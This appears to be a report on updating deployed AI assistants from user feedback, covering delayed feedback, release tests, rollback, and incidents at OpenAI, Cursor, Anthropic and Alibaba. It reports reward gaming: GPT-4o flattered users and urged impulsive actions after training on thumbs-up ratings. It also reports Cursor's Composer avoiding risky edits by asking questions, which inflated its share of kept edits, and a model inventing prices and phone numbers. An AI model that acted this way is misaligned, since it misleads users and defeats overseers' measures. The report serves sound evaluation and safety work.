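Cursor avoids most of the problem by training quickly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab model and collect data for the next update. With over 400 million requests a day, a short period provides plenty of data. For Composer, the coding assistant, collecting reactions, training, testing and releasing the update take about five hours in total. Jackson and colleagues say this keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. They expect older data to make noisy rewards harder to learn from and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

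The method depends on users reacting within the cycle. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. But Jackson and colleagues expect assistants to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours or less. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. A six-hour task would also outlast a version that is replaced after five hours. If the company switched models during the task, the record would need to list the model version used for each step.

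In the flight example, the short cycle would work for the 10:06 complaint if the company collected reactions to A until noon and used them to turn A into B by 15:00, because the complaint would then be about the version being trained. But the company would have to match "wrong date" to the booking and check the ticket within those few hours. If it trained on the raw log instead, it would penalise the luggage answer, even though the data was fresh. The cancellation would miss the cycle because it reaches the company 88 hours after the booking. By then, a company with Cursor's pace could have released 17 more versions.

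### Discarding runs when the skills change

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that updates both its skills and its weights. When failures accumulate, a language model writes new skills from them, and these take effect immediately. The system trains the weights only while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard, so training may start long after a run, when the skills have already changed.

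The system labels each run with the number of the skill generation that produced it. When the skills change, the system deletes all older runs from the weight-training data. Otherwise, training would penalize the model for an error that a new skill has already corrected. The published algorithm also sends failed runs only to the skill writer, so weight training never uses them.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays, in two parts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

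| Assistant | 30-day part | 14-day part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, unchanged | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.2 with new skills | 44.0 | 49.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5, unchanged | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 with new skills | 28.3 | 26.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 with new skills and weight training | 40.6 | 39.6 |

In the 30-day part, skills alone left the share of Kimi's files that passed every check at 2.0%, and weight training raised it to 16.5%. The two kinds of update complement each other in this simulation. But no system in the comparison kept its old runs, so the results can't show how much the deletion rule contributed.

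Deleting earlier runs whenever the skills change can also leave too few to train on. If the system needs 500 runs before it can train, gets 100 a day and changes its skills every three days, it will never hold more than about 300, so it will never train. Adding a skill for backing up files would also mean deleting runs about flights, which the skill doesn't affect. Since the assistant retrieves only the skills relevant to each task, a company could keep the runs for which the assistant wouldn't have retrieved any of the new skills.

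If version B is A plus a skill for repeating the date before paying, this rule would delete the booking from the training data, which is good because it also removes the misplaced +1 for "Perfect, thanks." If the new skill is about hotels, the rule would still delete the booking, and B may keep booking the wrong day.

### Rerunning old errors on the current version

A company can also discard the failed answer and use the failed request to test version B, training only if B makes the same error. For the flight, the test consists of the original request, the state of the memory at 10:02 and a check that the ticket is for 15 June. The check should examine the ticket rather than B's reply, because B may tell the customer the right date and still enter the wrong one in the form.

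Suppose B books the wrong day in 20 of 100 simulated runs, even with the misfiled note linked to the right trip. The company would then train on those 100 runs. B just produced them, so they are on-policy and every importance weight is 1. The company would use the old complaint only for the question and the standard for judging the answers.

If B still makes the error 5% of the time, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing it, and the company needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Rerunning 1,000 old complaints 59 times each before every release would be expensive. Five runs have an 83% chance of catching an error that occurs 30% of the time, so a company could start with five per complaint and add more for paid bookings and other serious matters. It should also vary the dates and destinations, since B may have learned the right answer to this one request without learning to read dates.

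Rerunning suits late feedback best, because even a cancellation that arrives 17 versions later still provides a usable question. It doesn't work when only the original user can judge the answer, such as a new draft of a personal letter. None of the studies above compares rerunning with reweighting or discarding, so the argument for it is that fresh outputs should avoid the problems of old ones.

The company could also combine the three practices. It could train quickly on reactions that it can check within hours, use the version labels to find runs that no longer match the assistant, and rerun the ones that drew complaints about serious errors.

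### Corrections that expire

A correction can become outdated even if the assistant never changes. Suppose a user writes that the baggage limit is 30 kg, and the airline's record for that fare confirms it. If the airline lowers the limit to 23 kg in November, training on that correction afterward will teach the assistant something false. Discarding training data past a fixed age doesn't solve this, because a correction about a ticket price may be wrong by the evening, while "I said YES or NO only" is still valid after two years.

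The company should therefore store an expiry date with each correction that depends on a changeable fact, along with the source that confirmed it. Some facts have a natural expiry date, such as the end of a timetable or the next election. For others, the company can set a date based on how often such facts change. If 2% of baggage rules change each month, about 11% of the stored corrections about them will be wrong after six months. To keep the share below 5%, the company would have to recheck them about every two and a half months. When a correction expires, the company should remove it from the training data until it has been confirmed again.

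An expired fact remains in the weights of a model that has already learned it. The company needs to train the model on the new fact, or give the assistant a current source and check that the assistant uses it.

Test questions made from old complaints need expiry dates too. If the expected answer is still "30 kg" after the airline lowers its limit, the company would mark B's correct answer wrong and might then train the error back in. If the company reruns the flight question in July, "15 June" refers to a date in the past or to the following year, so the simulation has to set the clock to the day of the original request.

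## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an update

A candidate version trained on checked and current lessons may still be worse than the one in service. If the company in the flight example trains version B on B's mistakes with dates, the resulting version C may read dates correctly but handle refunds worse than B did. The company needs to find this out before many customers use C, and it needs a way to return to B if it finds out too late.

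### The order of checks

The first checks involve no users. After that, more people get the candidate each time it passes.

| Check | Who uses version C | Example of a fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Nobody | Wrong dates on simulated bookings |
| Tests for known side effects | Nobody | Longer answers, flattery, needless questions |
| Expert trial use | Staff | A fault that no test covers |
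| Small A/B test | A few randomly chosen users | More repeated requests |
| Staged release | 5% of users, then 25%, then most | Errors that occur only on some servers |
| Group kept on version B | Everyone else | More cancellations after several weeks |

If C fails at any point, the company withdraws it, along with the lessons behind the failure.

The fixed tests must contain nothing the company has trained on, because a model can score well by repeating memorized answers. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly retrains a small model, applies this rule to all four checks that a candidate must pass and counts any check that nobody has run as failed.

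To show improvement, the candidate must beat the current version in a sign test, which counts only the groups of related questions on which the two versions differ. The test gives the probability of a lead at least as large as the candidate's if each group were a coin toss. This probability can be at most 5%. With ten differing groups, the candidate must win at least nine, because the probability is 1% for nine wins but 5.5% for eight. With fewer than five differing groups, no result can pass.

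A candidate also fails if its accuracy on any earlier release's test set drops by more than five points. Some tolerance is necessary because scores vary by chance, but small losses can add up. If a company measured each drop only against the previous version, ten releases could each lose four points and all pass. It should therefore also compare candidates with a much older version.

Scores on unseen questions become less reliable when a company uses them to choose among many candidates. Suppose 20 candidates would each get 80% of all such questions right, and their errors are unrelated. On a test of 400 questions, the best of the 20 will score about 84% by luck. Testing the winner on a second, reserved set of questions would show that it is no better than the others.

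Tests for side effects mostly come from past failures, such as the extra comments in GitHub's code completions. For version C, the company should include customers who actually want to fly on 14 June in its tests, since a model trained on this complaint may have learned to avoid that date.

Experts then use the candidate freely. Someone who reads 200 answers has an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 100, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000. The company should decide beforehand which findings will stop the release, so that managers don't have to weigh an expert's vague unease against good scores.

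In the A/B test, the company should assign each user, rather than each message, to one version, so that a late complaint about "my booking" can concern only that version. Both versions also have to run at the same time. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that when conditions are already shifting, they keep shifting during the comparison, and the same shift may have distorted the new version's training. For example, an assistant retrained on complaints from an airline strike may do well in a test during the strike and badly the week after.

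For a staged release, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving changed instructions to 5–10% of traffic and monitoring errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. According to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn limits the risk by first trying new behaviour in new workflows with little traffic, then extending it to busier ones.

### Why the release measure must differ from the reward

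Training raises the reward, whether or not the reward measures what the company wants. Suppose the company rewards the assistant when customers thank it. Versions B and C both book the wrong day in 5% of cases, but C writes warmer confirmation messages, so the share of customers who thank the assistant rises from 40% to 50%. If the company also bases the release decision on thanks, C will look much better than B, although comparing tickets with requests would show no improvement in accuracy.

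*G-CAST* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for updating Yuancai, an assistant for business buyers on Alibaba's wholesale platform 1688. Over four periods, the assistant went from 4 tools to 23, and users' requests became more complex. The original model scored 0.91 on requests from the first period but only 0.64 on requests from all four. The researchers therefore retrained the model for each period and also changed the training reward, for example to check whether the model followed a skill's written procedure.

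The researchers scored every model with one frozen evaluation reward. If they had judged each model by the reward in use at the time, a higher score could have meant a better model or a more lenient reward. The test contained 100 requests from each period, which they set aside before training and never used for training or developing the reward.

Changes to the training reward also had to be tested. When Yu and colleagues examined outputs with high rewards, they found two recurring kinds of error, with false-positive rates of 84% and 82%. The model had used a suitable search tool but gave prices, web addresses or phone numbers that weren't in the results. The researchers wrote a penalty for such details and began training with it only after it had caught known errors without changing the scores of known good outputs.

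In an experiment on the first three periods, a model trained with the old reward scored 0.881. A single update to the reward, with no further checks, raised the score to 0.893, and updates that had to pass the checks raised it to 0.929. In live use, the system's checks rejected three candidate models and two proposed rewards.

The comparison with AutoTrainess, another automatic training system, shows why a company should check results on old and new tasks separately. In the fourth period, AutoTrainess raised its model's average score from 0.754 to 0.791. The model's score on new requests rose from 0.343 to 0.543, but its score on old ones fell from 0.891 to 0.874. G-CAST improved on both. AutoTrainess's drop is small enough to be chance, and a five-point limit would have allowed it, but the average alone would also have hidden a larger drop.

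A frozen measure can still miss the same errors as the training reward. From the third period on, G-CAST's training reward had the same components as the frozen one, so an error that neither counted could grow unnoticed. The frozen reward was also the final version, including the penalty for made-up details, so the researchers could score the earliest models with it only in retrospect. A company deciding whether to release an update needs evidence from another source, such as tickets, refunds or a human review of randomly chosen outputs. Yu and colleagues also studied only one product and one family of models.

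### Releasing before the complaints arrive

Suppose an assistant gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's sometimes does, and complaints about it have a mean delay of 24 hours. As before, the delays follow an exponential distribution. If the assistant produces outputs at a steady rate, their ages range from zero to five hours when the next version ships. Averaging 1 − exp(−u/24) over all ages u in that range gives the share of complaints that have arrived:

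1 − (24/5)·(1 − exp(−5/24)) ≈ 9.7%

If a version gives 10,000 answers and 1,000 of them eventually draw a complaint, the company will have received only 97 of those complaints when it releases the next version. It won't have 900 until 58 hours after it released the first version, and by then it will have released eleven newer versions.

Most of the complaints that arrive while a version is in service are therefore about earlier versions. Suppose the company normally receives 100 complaints every five hours, and a new version doubles the complaint rate. During the new version's five hours in service, the total rises only to about 110, an increase that could easily be chance. If the company counts only complaints about the new version's own outputs, it receives about 19 when it would expect 10, which is much harder to explain by chance. The company can make this second count because the feedback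 record includes a version label.

The table gives the share of reactions that have arrived by the next release for four illustrative delays.

| Reaction | Mean delay | Release every 5 hours | Every day | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a code edit | 10 minutes | 97% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Repeating a request | 1 hour | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| Complaining about an answer | 24 hours | 10% | 37% | 86% |
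| Cancelling a flight | 72 hours | 3% | 15% | 61% |

An A/B test that lasts from one release to the next can detect harms in the first two rows, but it needs far more users to detect slower harms. Once all the complaints are in, a company needs about 15,000 outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 10% to 11%. If the mean delay is 24 hours, complaints after five hours would cover only 0.97% of outputs in one group and 1.07% in the other, and detecting that difference takes about 170,000 outputs in each group. With the same delay, even by the end of the 48-hour watch recommended for changed instructions, the company would have received only 57% of the complaints about outputs from that period.

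*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes the timing of a decision as a choice of how many outcomes to observe. In one example, a company reviews an experiment after 2.8 weeks, when seven of the ten planned groups of customers have joined but only two have final results. The company can wait for the remaining results or rely partly on early signs.

A company can release an update sooner when its outcomes appear quickly. For example, it can release changes to code suggestions within hours, because developers quickly undo bad edits, and hold changes to flight bookings for longer, because their outcomes take longer to appear.

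For harms that only the traveller can discover, the company can compare one group that gets every update with another that stays on the old version. With a release every five hours, the first group goes through about 34 versions in a week. A difference between the groups shows that an update did harm, but not which one. If a single release caused it, the company can find that release in at most six comparisons by testing the version halfway through the sequence, then the one halfway through the remaining range, and so on. Each comparison would take days if it relied on cancellations, so simulated bookings are preferable where they reproduce the fault.

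Experience from other online services suggests that short tests usually show correctly whether a change helps or harms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, cites a study of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the release decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

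The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook stopped using some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed fewer videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks but higher after three months.

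These results come mainly from feeds, searches and recommendations, and Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. If flattery works like clickbait, a two-week test could favour a flattering assistant that users later tire of. The safest way to find out would be to keep a group of users on the old version for several months.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

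OpenAI ran offline tests, expert trials, safety evaluations and a small A/B test before releasing its GPT-4o update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. It published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

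According to the second account, OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests specifically measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

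OpenAI was less certain about the causes. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have produced the flattery together. The company believed that these changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without one of the changes, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

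The A/B test also measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-up could therefore do well on part of the test. Waiting longer might not have solved this, since the problem became obvious within two days of full use. OpenAI concluded that the test lacked the right measures.

The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to add flattery tests, give more weight to experts' judgements and sometimes offer new models to volunteers first. It had already said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. A flattery test would help prevent a repeat of this failure, but Williams and colleagues'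 models, which encouraged only the most susceptible users, did no worse than before on standard flattery tests.

### Cursor's live tests and the missing edits

Cursor runs each candidate through a set of coding tests before release, and has also published results from live users. In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
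| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and the first two are harder to fake than a thumbs-up. But Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. Training also uses rewards derived from users' responses, so these measures may be close to the ones the model was trained to improve.

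Composer once avoided risky edits by asking questions, which shows how such measures can mislead. Suppose the old version makes edits in response to 800 of 1,000 requests, and users keep 640 of them, or 80%. A new version makes only the 500 easiest edits, and users keep 450, or 90%. The share of edits kept rises by 10 points, but users get 190 fewer useful edits. The number of dissatisfied messages might also fall, since a question gives users little to object to.

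Cursor caught the problem because it also monitored how often the model made edits. The equivalent for flight bookings is to track correct tickets per 1,000 requests as well as the share of tickets that are correct.

### Tracing general complaints to one change

OpenAI had a single recent release to suspect. Sometimes a company knows only that users are unhappy, and several recent changes could be responsible.

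Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how users began to report worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025. At first, the company couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent far more requests to those servers, including 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Two more faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the software discard the most probable next word.

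About 30% of users of the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later messages in the same conversation usually went to those servers too, so some users got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic had run standard tests and tried changes on small groups first. The tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect a routine change to its servers.

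An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose 10% of normal requests draw a complaint, compared with 20% of misdirected ones. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.08%, too small a change to notice. Even in the worst hour it would reach only 11.6%. If the company had recorded which servers produced each answer, it could have compared the two complaint rates directly. The feedback record should therefore include the server configuration as well as the version, because the same weights can produce different answers on different machines.

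Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the diagnosis was still changing on 12 September, when engineers found that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change behind the third fault for Sonnet 4 too, although it hadn't managed to reproduce the problem there. A company needn't wait for proof that a change caused a fault before reversing it, if the reversal does little harm.

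Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a similar problem, tracing complaints to three changes that affected different users at different times.

| Change | In service | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| A fault that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
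| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Code quality fell |

Together they looked like a broad, irregular decline. The instruction to give shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect only when they ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop. InfoQ (2026) adds that staff had been using different builds from the public. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to these instructions more broadly, and to use a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence.

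Comparing users who encountered a change with users who didn't can separate overlapping faults. Suppose that in mid-March, when the lower reasoning setting was already in place, 8% of sessions with an idle hour drew a complaint, compared with 5% of the rest. In early April, the rates were 18% and 6%. The complaint rate rose by 10 points for sessions with an idle hour and by only 1 point for the others, which points to the second change in the table. The March figures are necessary because people who leave a session idle may have harder tasks to begin with.

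Users can supply this kind of evidence. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in her audit. But the files recorded what the assistant did at each step, which gives engineers more evidence than a complaint that it has become worse. Anthropic says specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults.

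### Withdrawing the version and its lessons

A company can withdraw a version quickly only if it has kept the previous one ready to run. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, each release has a permanent record of the version it came from, the datasets and settings used to train it, and its test results. A single command switches users back to that earlier version. LinkedIn's system can likewise return to earlier instructions and search settings without retraining the model.

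Returning to the old version is often better than training on more corrections. In one case in *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system added 17 training examples to fix two remaining errors, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. The system discarded the update instead of adding more examples. In a spam detection test, it alternated between training the model to catch more spam and training it to let genuine messages through, and testing revealed an overcorrection each time.

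Suppose the booking's +1 for "Perfect, thanks." was mistakenly included in the data for version C, and C books more wrong dates than B. If the company restores B's weights, the +1 is still in its data, and the next night's training could use it again.

| What C leaves behind | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Lessons used to train C | Suspend them and check them again; remove the +1 |
| Reactions to C's outputs | Keep them under C's label, but don't use them as rewards until checked |
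| Requests that C handled badly | Add some to the fixed tests and use others for training |
| Notes and skills that C wrote | Remove them or check them again |
| Flights that C booked | Compare each ticket with its request |

If only one batch of lessons is faulty, the company can find it by retraining from B on half of the batches at a time. This won't work if the damage comes from a combination, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o. The company may then have to add the batches back one by one and run all the tests after each addition.

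Reactions to a withdrawn version need particular care. While GPT-4o was flattering its users, some of them presumably pressed thumbs-up because of the flattery. Training on those ratings later could bring the behaviour back even with the original reward settings. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take appropriate measures against such feedback loops. Under the July 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I.

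The flights in the last row of the table are the most urgent, because no change to the assistant will correct a ticket it has already issued. The company can use the version label to list C's bookings and warn the affected travellers while they can still change their flights.
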